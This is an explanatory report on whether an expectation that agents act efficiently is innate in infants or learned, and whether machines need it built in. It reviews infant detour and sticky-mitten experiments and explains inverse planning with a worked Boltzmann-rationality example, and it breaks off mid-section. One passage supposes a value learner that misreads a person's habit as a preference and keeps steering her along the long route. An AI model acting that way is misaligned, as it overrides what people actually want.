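# Built-in rational-agent priors versus learning theory of mind from data

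## What is the disagreement about?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, preferences and beliefs to an agent, such as a person, an animal, or a cartoon shape that moves by itself. Infants show parts of this ability before they can talk. Psychologists and AI researchers disagree about where it comes from, and whether a machine can learn it from data or engineers have to build some of it in first.

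A simple scene illustrates most of the dispute. A shape moves across a screen towards an object, curving around a wall in its way. It does this several times, and then the wall disappears but the object stays where it was. Most adults would now expect the shape to go straight to the object, even though they have never seen it do so. An observer that only extended the movements it had seen would predict the same curve again. To predict the straight line, the observer has to treat the curve as a means of reaching the object by the shortest open route, which is now straight.

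That prediction assumes that agents have goals and tend to reach them efficiently. This assumption is called a rational-agent prior, because in Bayesian statistics a "prior" is what a learner assumes before seeing the evidence, which here is the behaviour of a particular agent. Machine learning has a broader term, inductive bias, for anything in a learner's design that makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. "It always takes the curve" and "it takes the shortest open route to the object" fit every trial with the wall equally well, so a learner can't choose between them from those trials alone. Its preference has to come from its design or from what it has already learned about other agents.

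The scene belongs to a line of infant research that goes back to 1995, when *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues) reported that one-year-olds interpret an agent's movements as those of a rational agent. Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers use violation of expectation, a test that infers an observer's predictions from which of two outcomes surprises it more. Infants usually show surprise by looking longer. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used a version that begins with eight familiarisation trials, which show examples of an agent's behaviour before the test outcome. The agent then either takes a straight path, which is new but efficient, or repeats its earlier curved path, which is familiar but no longer efficient. An observer who tracks only appearances should be more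 surprised by the straight path, while one who expects efficiency should be more surprised by the curve. A machine can take the same test if its designers compute a numerical measure of its surprise, which is why both infant researchers and AI researchers now use the scene, though their fields otherwise share few methods.

### Core knowledge and start-up software

In *Initial knowledge* (1994), the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that the knowledge infants show early in life is innate. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she counted at least six systems of this "core knowledge", covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places these systems between perception and belief. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they represent things nobody can see directly, such as an object's solidity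 or the intention behind a movement. She also thinks they are ancient, since other animals seem to share them.

The central idea in Spelke's system for agents is that they cause things to happen and act efficiently towards goals. She includes almost no detail about people in this system. Newborns watch the movements of a human and a hen with equal attention. Three-month-olds do not yet assume that a reaching hand is directed at an object rather than a place, although they quickly learn a particular actor's goal when they get suitable evidence. Young infants also show little grasp of cooperation. On her account, the innate part is a general principle that helps infants learn the details about people quickly.

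Nativists argue from evolution as well as from experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, learning takes time and ignorance is dangerous where survival is at stake, so creatures may well have evolved innate knowledge of whatever has stayed constant through their history. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in a commentary on Spelke's book, note that the usual explanations for core knowledge are that it is hard to learn or that it helps in learning about the world. They add that it may also help in learning about the mind itself. These are reasons why evolution might have supplied an expectation about agents, but infant experiments are needed to test whether it did.

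Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) did the most to bring the idea to AI, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They listed ingredients that they thought machines of the time lacked, including two pieces of developmental "start-up software": intuitive physics, for objects, and intuitive psychology, for agents. Their running example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learned to play from screen images and the score, practiced for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional gamer it was compared with, and reached less than a tenth of human-level performance. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

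Two authors testing their own thesis are a small sample. The Atari figures are also out of date. Improved versions of the network had already reached 96% of the professional's score when the paper came out, though they still needed far more practice than a person does, and game-playing systems have changed a great deal since. The explanation of what those two minutes of video provide is more durable. A viewer who assumes that the expert wants to do well, and who sees the expert avoid the birds, can conclude that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one. The viewer can learn about the world from someone else's choices only by assuming that those choices serve a goal.

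Lake and colleagues also considered whether intuitive psychology is just a collection of visual cues. Suppose agent A heads for a box and agent B blocks the way. A simple rule, "whoever blocks another agent is bad", matches the judgment most people would make. But B might be stopping a villain. Or the box might hold something harmful that A doesn't know about, in which case B is protecting A. If A knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. Each change to the story needs another exception to the rule, whereas an observer who represents goals and beliefs can handle all of them in the same way. Lake and colleagues therefore doubted that a network trained purely to predict would end up with real concepts of agents and goals. They conceded that such a network might approximate what infants do if it had a tremendous number of training examples, and much of the later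 argument is about that possibility.

### The case for letting machines learn it

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version of the target article in 2017, together with 27 commentaries. In one of these, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, that prior knowledge must guide learning, and that the mental states of others are among the things most worth having prior knowledge about. They disagreed about who should build the models, and wanted agents to construct their own "with minimal human hand-engineering".

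Part of the case for learning from data is that few domains are understood well enough to build in by hand. Critics of built-in priors pointed out that physics and theory of mind have mature sciences that a designer can copy from, but nobody has a comparable formal theory of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. If a general machine must cope with all of these, hand-building one domain at a time looks hopeless. This is a good argument about general intelligence but a weaker one about theory of mind, because the critics accept that theory of mind is one of the few domains where hand-building can work.

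Another part of the disagreement bears more directly on agents. Lake and colleagues had objected that a rival neural network, which learned new handwritten characters from one example, first needed extensive pretraining (earlier training on other data). Botvinick and colleagues replied that it is unclear why a pre-installed model should be preferable to knowledge acquired in pretraining. A designer who writes down how characters work, or how agents choose, draws on a lifetime of experience, which is the designer's own pretraining. Counting only the machine's data therefore understates how much data the hand-built model depends on.

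They also argued that a model is worth using if it supports good action, whether or not it is strictly true. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is accurate enough for everyday purposes but not for particle physics. Applied to theory of mind, this suggests that a machine might do best with whichever model of human choice suits its tasks, even if that model does not treat people as efficient planners. They did not draw this conclusion in the commentary, but it becomes important wherever people fail to act efficiently.

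Botvinick and colleagues still accepted some built-in assumptions. They noted that image-recognition networks had succeeded partly because designers gave them a bias called translational invariance, which makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. They were willing to add similar assumptions about causes and about how wholes consist of parts, as long as these were generic and the content was learned. A companion commentary, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017), described work on how deep networks could learn the ability to build on prior knowledge.

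In this report, the core-knowledge view is that infants start with innate principles about agents and that machines need built-in equivalents to match infants. The scaling view is that general learners acquire such principles from enough suitable data, without a hand-built model of agents. Neither label fits the founding texts exactly. Spelke's claim is about infants. Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about the origins of their ingredients, which need not be innate or built in. Botvinick and colleagues named learning from limited data as a key challenge and never claimed that more data would be enough.

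In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) called for AI to move from "big data for small tasks" to "small data for big tasks", and listed intent and utility (what an agent is trying to do, and what it values) among five core domains of common sense. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined the hypothesis that large models which process both images and text fail at simple tasks because they lack core knowledge. They tested 230 such models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. The models did worse on abilities that children develop early than on ones that develop late, and larger models showed smaller gains, or none, on the early abilities. These results seem to support the case for core knowledge, but less clearly for knowledge about agents, because Li and colleagues classify intentionality, which they define as seeing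 what others want, among the late abilities, on which models did comparatively well.

### Three questions that people run together

People on both sides conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether infants are born expecting agents to act rationally, whether machines must have that expectation built in, and how large the built-in part has to be.

For infants, the question is whether an expectation about agents, specifically, is unlearned. Spelke and Kinzler point out in *Innateness, Learning, and Rationality* that every learning mechanism needs some unlearned abilities, if only to detect its inputs and draw inferences from them. Spelke thinks infants' unlearned abilities include an expectation about agents, as part of one connected set of abstract concepts. Stojnić and colleagues discuss her account alongside two others, one in which infants have an intuitive understanding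 of agents' mental states and one in which they build up their knowledge piece by piece from their own experience of acting.

Even if Spelke is right, it doesn't follow that engineers must program the expectation in. Evolution had a very long time to adapt infants to a world full of agents, and a long training run on records of agents might give a machine the same expectation. Lake and colleagues themselves quote the textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds, and say that their article has little bearing on AI research that does not aim to build humanlike systems.

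Suppose instead that infants learn the expectation by reaching for things themselves. This could favour either the scaling view or the case for built-in priors. The infants would have learned the expectation, but from experience that a machine trained on videos lacks, so the machine's designers might have to build it in.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no amount of data would produce the expectation, that the amount an infant gets would not, or only that building the expectation in is more efficient. If a network fails the wall test after modest training, that is evidence for the second claim but very little evidence for the first.

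The remaining disagreement is about how much is built in. At one extreme, the observer has a full model of rational choice, with a planner that takes an agent's beliefs and utilities (numbers for how much the agent values each outcome) and returns the actions that serve them best. The observer can then infer an agent's goals by working out which goals would have led the planner to act as the agent did, a method called inverse planning. At the other extreme, Lake and colleagues cite a 2012 proposal by Shimon Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that a tendency to notice things that move other things could get a learner started on the concept of agency. They warn that a bias that takes one sentence to state may still need a lot of computation, because the learner has to pick out objects and analyse their motion before it can notice that one of them moved another.

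*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the research group behind the 1995 study, takes one intermediate position. It begins with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's mental state. The paper argues that one-year-olds explain actions by their outcomes, and that children later extend this into explanations by mental states. If so, an infant can pass the wall test by relating the path to the object and the obstacles, without any notion of wanting or believing. Passing would then show that the infant has a rational-agent prior, but not that it has a full theory of mind.

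The size of the prior is therefore independent of its origin. Someone could think infants are born with the expectation, but that it is only a modest rule about outcomes and routes. Someone else could think infants learn everything about agents, and still build a complete planner into a robot because planners are well understood and data about people is hard to collect.

### Why it matters for machines that infer values

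The wall scene has higher stakes for a value learner, a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour or choices. Suppose a person keeps walking the long way round after the wall has gone. She may like the longer walk, she may not know that the wall is gone, or she may be following a habit that she would gladly drop if someone pointed it out. Each explanation combines a goal with an account of how it led to the walking, and all three fit what the machine saw. Researchers have proved formally that behaviour reveals goals only given some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. The models that Lake and colleagues favour assume that people are approximately rational planners, and work back from actions to utilities and beliefs. If a value learner applied that assumption too strictly, and took for granted that she knew the wall was gone, it would conclude that she prefers the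 long route, and might keep steering her along it in an attempt to help. A machine that learned from data how people behave would have the same problem, because it would also rely on an assumption about how goals lead to actions, one that came from its training data instead of from a programmer.

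## Do infants start out expecting agents to act efficiently?

By the end of their first year, infants expect agents to act efficiently. Researchers disagree about how early this expectation appears and what experience it requires. Most of the evidence comes from the looking times of infants between three and twelve months old. Younger infants have had less time to learn, but even three-month-olds have spent three months watching people, so finding the expectation at that age doesn't prove that it was present at birth.

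### Detours in the first year

An infant who looks longer at the curved path after the wall has gone may just find curves more interesting. The detour experiments use a control group to guard against this. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) describes the design in detail. One group of infants watches an agent leap over an obstacle to reach an object. The control group watches the same leaps, but the obstacle stands beyond the object, where it blocks nothing. Both groups watch until their attention drops (habituation), and then the obstacle is removed. Only the infants who saw the agent clear the obstacle then look longer at another leap than at a straight path. Gergely and colleagues tested 12-month-olds, and the same group later reported evidence from nine-month-olds watching a computer animation, as *Teleological origins of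 mentalistic action explanations* recounts.

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. The observer takes the state an action ends in to be its goal only if the action was an efficient way to reach that state, given the physical constraints on the agent. If a ball jumps over a barrier and stops beside another ball, the observer can interpret the jump as an efficient way to approach the other ball. Without the barrier, the same jump is inefficient, so the observer has no grounds for calling the end state a goal.

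An observer who knows two of the three elements can infer the third. Liu and Spelke cite experiments in which infants used the efficiency assumption to predict the layout of a hidden part of the scene, and others in which infants predicted how an unfinished action would end. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes further studies in which inefficient movement seemed to prevent infants of 7 to 12 months from treating an action as goal-directed.

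The same review describes an experiment in which infants of six to eight months saw two actions. In one, an arm reached efficiently by snaking around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. In the other, which was possible but inefficient, the actor unnecessarily moved other objects out of the way before reaching for the goal. The infants looked longer at the inefficient action. If infants understood actions only by comparing them with movements they had seen people make, the impossible arm should have surprised them more.

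Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, notes a competing proposal from several theorists that infants rely on cues in an object's motion. Infants might use such cues to identify agents, but the cues don't explain why infants respond differently to leaps with identical motion depending on where the obstacle stands.

By ten months, infants also seem to use the effort an agent makes to reach a goal to judge how much the agent values it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found that when an agent makes more effort to reach one object than another, infants infer that it prefers the first. But they don't apply this reasoning everywhere. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, infants recognised what a struggling character was trying to do, yet did not distinguish a helper who reduced the effort that character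 needed from one who made similar movements that didn't help. A principle about one agent's route to one object is much narrower than a general theory of how agents weigh effort against benefit.

### Reaching for an object or for a place

An infant cannot judge whether an action is efficient without some idea of its goal. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published the standard test of whether infants identify one. An actor repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, say a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the infants habituate, the toys swap places. The actor then reaches either to the same side as before, where the bear now is, or to the ball in its new position. Six-month-olds look longer when the actor reaches for the bear, even though that movement is more familiar. They have apparently encoded the original reach as being for the ball rather than as a movement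 to the left.

Both test reaches are equally direct, so this result doesn't show whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Infants could have half of a rational-agent prior, expecting agents to have goals but not to reach them efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues used their Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tests for infants and machines, and found that infants have both expectations by 11 months, even for simple shapes moving across a screen.

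### What six-month-olds expect

The results of the original detour experiments could have several simpler explanations. Infants might know only that agents go straight when their path is clear, without expecting them to minimize effort. They might learn during the experiment that this particular agent is efficient. Or they might notice that the agent always jumps just high enough to clear the barrier, and expect it to do the same in the test. Liu and Spelke designed three experiments, each with 20 six-month-olds, to rule out these explanations.

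In the first experiment, a red ball with eyes and a smile moved towards a blue cone, and a grey barrier fell in its way. The ball backed up and jumped over, always matching its jump to the height of the barrier. At test, the barrier was much lower than any the infants had seen. The ball cleared it with either a new, low jump or a familiar high jump that was now wasteful. Both paths were curved, so infants could not have told them apart just by expecting the ball to go straight. They looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4.

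High jumps were also faster, because every jump took the same time, and infants may prefer to watch faster movements. The second experiment therefore repeated the movements with the barrier beyond the cone. Infants now looked at the two jumps for about the same time (11.2 seconds for the high one and 12.8 for the low one). The difference between the two experiments was statistically significant, but the groups had only 20 infants each, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.081) when Liu and Spelke removed one unusually influential infant.

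The third experiment is the most informative. Infants first watched the ball make pointless jumps, with the barrier beyond the cone. Then, for the first time, a barrier landed in the ball's path. They had no evidence that the ball moved efficiently and no chance to learn how its jumps related to obstacles in its way, but they still looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds versus 10.2).

Liu and Spelke call the expectation of efficiency an overhypothesis, a general assumption that a learner brings to each new agent, which effectively makes it a rational-agent prior. Infants in the earlier control groups did not expect a wasteful agent to act efficiently, but those displays did not present the agent with a new obstacle.

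It is less clear whether infants have any idea of effort or only expect agents to take the shortest or least curved path. Liu and Spelke suggest testing this by holding path length constant and varying the force or planning that an action needs. The experiments also don't show where the expectation comes from. Six-month-olds have seen many people walk around furniture and reach for cups, and many have begun reaching for things themselves, so they may have learned it from experience.

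### Learning from one's own hands

Infants usually start to reach for and grasp objects at four to five months, shortly before the age at which Woodward's test gives clear results. This timing suggests that infants learn about goals from having goals themselves. An infant who reaches for a rattle finds that her movement serves a purpose, that objects can block her hand, and that a direct reach works best when nothing is in the way. She could then apply these lessons to other people. Some versions of this theory appeal to mirror neurons, brain cells found in monkeys that respond both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

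If the theory is right, infants who get the experience sooner should also gain the understanding sooner. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested this with 30 infants who were too young to grasp objects on their own. The infants wore Velcro mittens, now known as "sticky mittens", which let them pick up a Velcro-covered ball and teddy bear by swiping at them. Each infant had 200 seconds with the toys. Fifteen did this before taking Woodward's test, and the other fifteen took the test first.

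Of the fifteen infants who used the mittens before the test, eleven looked longer when the actor went for the new toy. Only four of the fifteen who took the test first did so. In the group that used the mittens first, the effect was stronger in infants who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens. It was unrelated to how long they had looked at the toys overall, which suggests that acting on the toys made the difference. In an earlier test by the same researchers, 16 three-month-olds without training had looked about equally at the two outcomes, even though the actor's hand was bare.

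Watching someone else act does not seem to be a good substitute for acting. Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, gave 30 three-month-olds active training and 30 others observational training, and reported an effect unique to active experience. Correlations at later ages support this. Sommerville and colleagues describe ten-month-olds who were better at identifying the goal of someone pulling a cloth to get a toy if they could systematically do so themselves. However, according to *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical appraisal of this research, most of what researchers know about the link between motor skill and social perception in early infancy comes from descriptive or correlational work. The two may be correlated because infants who develop quickly are ahead in both.

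Evidence from older children also supports a role for experience. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* reports an experiment in which preschoolers and adults watched people grasp a hammer to pound a peg. Adults distinguished efficient grasps from inefficient ones on every measure, including eye movements, pupil size and brain activity, while preschoolers did so on none. Children that age also have trouble planning such multi-step actions themselves. A child can expect people to choose the easiest grip without knowing which grip is easiest, so the result does not refute an early efficiency principle. It does show that the principle is of little use to an observer who doesn't know how much effort the alternatives take.

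### Do the mittens teach the expectation or reveal it?

Core-knowledge theorists accept that mittens training works but dispute what infants learn from it. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) combined the training with a detour test in five experiments on 112 three-month-olds. In the first three, 20 infants played for three minutes with sticky mittens, 20 played with mittens that had no Velcro and picked nothing up, and 20 had no training. All then watched an actor reach over a barrier for a ball. After the barrier was removed, the actor reached either straight across or in the same arch as before.

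Only the infants whose mittens had worked looked longer at the unnecessary arch. The other two groups, if anything, tended to look longer at the straight reach, which was new. Skerry and colleagues repeated the working-mittens condition with 26 infants and found the effect again. Another 26 had the same training but watched arched reaches with the barrier beyond the ball, where it blocked nothing, and they showed no preference at test.

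During training, the infants had played at a clear table with nothing between them and the toys, so they never had to reach around anything. Three minutes of this could hardly have taught them that people reach in an arch when something is in the way and stop when it is gone, yet they behaved as though they knew it. Skerry and colleagues conclude that the infants already had a general assumption that agents act efficiently, but lacked some specific fact needed to apply it.

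They use inverse planning to suggest what that fact might be. An observer who reasons this way needs to assume efficiency, but also to know what effects actions have and which goals are likely. An infant who doesn't know that a hand can pick up a ball has no reason to see the ball as the goal of a reach, and without a goal no path is more efficient than another. On this account, infants learn from the mittens what a hand can do, and then interpret reaches using the assumption of efficiency they already had.

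The mittens might also work by drawing attention to reaching. Sommerville and colleagues found that infants with experience using the mittens looked longer at the first reach they saw. But Skerry and colleagues point out that greater attention alone would not explain why the barrier's position mattered. The infants would have to attend specifically to things between an agent and its goal, which comes close to treating those things as constraints.

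Skerry and colleagues also argue against a learner that stores statistics about actions and their effects. If it had to learn the effects separately for each arrangement of objects, it would need extensive experience with many arrangements, and a few minutes at a clear table would not help with barriers. This argument is convincing against a learner that only records individual cases, but weaker against one that extracts a general rule, such as "hands go the shortest way that is open", and applies it to new layouts. Skerry and colleagues concede that infants might have learned such regularities by watching others over their first three months. They also cannot rule out that infants learned them from their own movements before the experiment, though they consider this unlikely.

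### Testing infants without mittens

If the mittens only reveal the expectation, researchers should be able to reveal it in some other way, but if infants learn it from their own reaching, no display should reveal it in infants who have never reached successfully. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had no training.

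Liu and colleagues started from two puzzling earlier results. Infants trained with mittens saw another person's reaches as aimed at a goal only if that person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, though infants who had learned what a goal is would be expected to generalize more broadly. Yet the infants in Skerry and colleagues' study had generalized far beyond their training when dealing with barriers. Liu and colleagues proposed that picking things up puzzles three-month-olds because they can't see the grip and weight that make it work. Sticky mittens simplify the event to a hand touching an object and the object changing. Liu (2021) describes three-month-olds without such experience as unsure whether reaching is an intentional action that causes anything.

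So the researchers showed infants a simpler event. An actor reached over a barrier and touched a ball with her fingertips, and the ball lit up and made a soft sound. Once the barrier was gone, infants looked longer at the arched reach (15.4 seconds) than at the straight one (12.4 seconds). A control group, which saw the same reaches with the barrier out of the way from the start, looked slightly longer at the straight reach.

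In the next experiment the hand stopped two centimetres above the ball, which lit up half a second later. Adults and older infants do not see events with such gaps as one thing causing another. The three-month-olds now looked equally at both reaches. Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 52 new infants. They registered their plan in advance, and the experimenters did not know which version each infant saw. Infants again looked longer at the arched reach when the hand touched the ball (12.2 seconds, versus 7.8 for the straight reach) and showed no reliable difference when it did not.

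The results for ordinary grasping were less conclusive. Infants showed no clear preference when the actor wore a glove to pick up the ball. They looked slightly longer at the arched reach when her hand was bare, but the difference between the two groups was not reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have underestimated three-month-olds by having the actor wear a mitten, which hides the shape of the hand.

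In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) found that three-month-olds without mittens training could infer whether an actor was reaching for an object or for a place, but did not do so when the actor's movements were passive. Infants this young seem to treat reaching as purposeful before they know what people usually reach for.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that infants must reach for things themselves before they can understand reaching. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), who are interested in motor experience, acknowledge in *Exploring infant action processing* that mittens training may work through the conceptual, statistical or causal information it provides rather than through motor experience itself. Liu and colleagues' own pooled analysis of ten experiments is compatible with both sides, since infants showed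 the expectation without training but showed it more robustly after training or when the cause was easy to see. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) try to reconcile two seemingly contradictory sets of findings, one in which three-month-olds need the mittens and one in which they do not.

Training infants on inefficient reaches would test more directly whether the mittens teach infants to expect efficiency or reveal an expectation they already have. Suppose a toy stuck to the mitten only when the infant's hand moved in a curve, even with nothing in the way. If infants learn from the mittens how people reach, they should then expect other people to reach in curves. If they learn only that reaching gets you the toy, they should still expect a straight reach once the barrier is gone. This experiment would be hard to run because three-month-olds have poor control of their arms.

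Even clear evidence for the revealing account would not show whether infants are born with the expectation or learn it by watching. Three-month-olds also may not have the full expectation. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper suggested that infants might look longer at the arched reach because it resembles the earlier event with the barrier missing, while the straight reach looks like a new event. Infants would then be noticing an obstacle that matters to an action without expecting the action to be efficient. Liu and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule this out. The objection applies less to Liu and Spelke's test at six months, because the barrier stays in place for both jumps.

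### Newborns and chicks

Human newborns have had very little to observe, so testing them comes close to ruling out learning by observation. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people see minds in moving shapes, reports that infants a few days old turn preferentially towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. According to Liu and colleagues, newborns also look longer at events in which one object appears to make another move than at similar events in which it does not appear to.

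Newly hatched chicks allow much tighter control, because experimenters can decide what they see from hatching onwards. Chicks imprint, or become attached to an object they see early in life. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara in which chicks raised under controlled conditions preferred to imprint on objects that had taken part in causal events. The study's title attributes to the chicks an innate sensitivity to "self-propelled causal agency".

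This is good evidence that some animals are tuned from the start to the kinds of motion that agents produce, but it doesn't show that they expect agents to act efficiently. A chick can prefer a self-moving object without predicting where it will go, and none of these displays requires the animal to compare a direct route with a detour. Liu and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had shown a newborn animal or human attributing causal powers to agents, let alone goals or costs.

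A preference for self-propelled motion would also help an infant learn how agents behave, because it would direct her attention to the things worth watching. Shimon Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a bias towards things that move other things, which would help a learner in the same way. The preference for self-propelled motion therefore fits both the view that evolution supplied an efficiency principle and the view that it supplied only a way of finding agents to learn from.

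A detour test on visually naive animals would do more to settle the question. Experimenters could raise chicks that have never seen an agent go around an obstacle, show them an agent doing so, then remove the obstacle and have the agent repeat the detour. If the chicks were surprised by the unnecessary detour, and a control group for which the obstacle had never been in the way was not, this would show that, at least in chicks, the expectation does not depend on watching efficient agents. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because people might have a principle that chicks lack.

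### How much the record supports

The main findings come from small groups of infants but are reasonably secure. Stojnić and colleagues repeated the object-goal and efficiency results at 11 months in a preregistered experiment, and Liu and colleagues did the same for their own touch-and-light result at three months. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found that infants respond to conceptually surprising events, not only to unfamiliar sights, which supports the method. The efficiency results at three months are the least secure, because both sets of experiments come from Harvard and have Spelke, the leading advocate of core knowledge, as a co-author.

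There is therefore strong evidence that infants have an abstract expectation of efficient action by six months. They apply it to a cartoon ball they had not seen before the experiment, facing a new obstacle, even after watching the ball act inefficiently. The evidence that this expectation is innate is less direct. It relies on how young the infants are and how little they can do with their hands, neither of which limits what they can see. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants learn that people cause changes by observing them over the first three months, or whether the ability to understand this develops before birth and guides what infants learn from the first people they meet.

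## How does a machine with a built-in model of rational agents work?

A designer can write the expectation of efficient action into a program, whether or not infants are born with it. The usual method is inverse planning, in which the machine runs a planner in reverse to infer the goals behind an agent's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out the method in full in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and tested it against adults' judgments. They compare it to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics because it recovers a scene from an image, while graphics turns a scene into an image.

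Their model is a mathematical version of the teleological stance. In it, an agent's action depends on its goal and the layout of its surroundings. The model doesn't represent the agent's beliefs separately, so in effect it assumes that the agent can see the whole map.

### Planning forwards

The map in these experiments is a grid, 17 squares wide and nine high, with walls and a few marked goals. A state is a complete description of where everything is at one moment. From any state the agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that isn't blocked by a wall, and each action has a cost. A step up, down or sideways costs 1. A diagonal step costs √2, or about 1.41, because it covers more distance. Standing still also costs 1, so an agent can't avoid costs by not moving. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. This kind of set-up is called a Markov decision process,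 and it can describe other tasks besides mazes. In golf, for example, the state includes the position of the ball, and every shot costs 1.

The planner then computes the smallest number of steps needed to reach a given goal from every square. This can be pictured as numbering the squares outwards from the goal. The goal gets 0, the squares beside it get 1, the squares beside those get 2, and so on, with each square keeping the lowest number it could get. A square just behind a wall may be very close to the goal in a straight line and still have a high number, because the agent has to walk around. The agent goes around walls, and goes straight when the way is clear, because those paths take the fewest steps, and the program contains no separate rule for either. If someone removes the wall, the planner recalculates the numbers for the new map, and the best path changes with them.

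Real agents sometimes take worse paths, so the machine also needs a rule for how often they do. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, named after a formula in physics that makes high-energy states exponentially rarer than low-energy ones:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here s is the current state, a is one of the actions available in it, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes that action. Q(s,a), the action's value given the goal, is minus the total cost of taking the action and then getting from the resulting state to the goal, so lower-cost options have higher values. The function exp is the exponential, which turns equal differences in value into equal ratios of probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The machine computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which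 is zero or higher, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, four steps from its goal. Stepping forward costs 1 and leaves three steps, so its Q is −4. Standing still has a Q of −5, and stepping back has a Q of −6. If β is 1, the agent steps forward with probability 0.67, stands still with probability 0.24 and steps back with probability 0.09. If β is 2, the probability of stepping forward rises to 0.87. If β is 0, the three actions are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability of stepping forward approaches 1, and the agent behaves like a perfect planner.

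Only differences in Q matter, so adding 100 to the Q of every available action would change nothing, but doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. A β of 1 therefore means little unless the units of cost are known, and values of β are not comparable between models that measure cost differently.

### Working back from actions to goals

So far the machine can only go from a goal to the actions it makes likely. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

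P(goal | actions, map) ∝ P(actions | goal, map) × P(goal | map)

The left-hand side is the probability of each goal given what the agent did, which is what the observer wants to know. The first term on the right comes from the planner and the choice rule. The designer has to supply the second term, the prior probability of each goal before the agent has moved.

One of the 2009 mazes shows what this adds to watching where an agent is heading. A wall stands between the agent and two goals, A and B, and a gap in the wall lies on the shortest route to B. The agent ignores the gap and goes around the end of the wall, and its latest moves then fit either goal. Suppose, for illustration, that going around is one unit longer than using the gap for an agent bound for B, and that the two routes are equally long for an agent bound for A. With β at 1, an agent bound for B would go around with probability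 0.27, and an agent bound for A with probability 0.5. If the goals were equally likely to begin with, A now has a probability of 0.65 and B has 0.35.

The people in the experiment judged much the same way, rating A nearly twice as likely as B. They apparently took into account a route the agent could have used but didn't. A simple rule based only on the agent's latest move cannot account for that unused route, and its ratings for the two goals were about equal.

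To predict what the agent will do next, the machine works out what the agent would do under each possible goal and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of the goal. The map can change between observation and prediction. Suppose the machine watches an agent go around a wall to reach an object, and the wall is then removed. The machine assigns most of the probability to the object being the goal. It then plans a route to the object on the new map and predicts a straight line, without needing to have seen that agent move in one.

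Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" in mazes like this one and rated the likelihood of three goals at various points along the way. The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the rule that uses only the latest move reached 0.96. In most of the animations the agent was plainly heading for one place, so almost any sensible method would have got those right. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from the few cases like the gap, where the methods make different predictions and people's judgments agreed with the planner's.

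Participants were also told that they were watching intelligent beings with goals. The experiments show that adults reason like this once they take something to be an agent, but not how people recognise an agent or whether infants do the same calculation.

### Noise, or a more complicated goal?

If this kind of machine can only consider single, fixed goals, it has to treat an agent's every departure from the shortest path as noise, which means inferring a low β. People also consider that the agent may have changed its mind or had an errand to do on the way.

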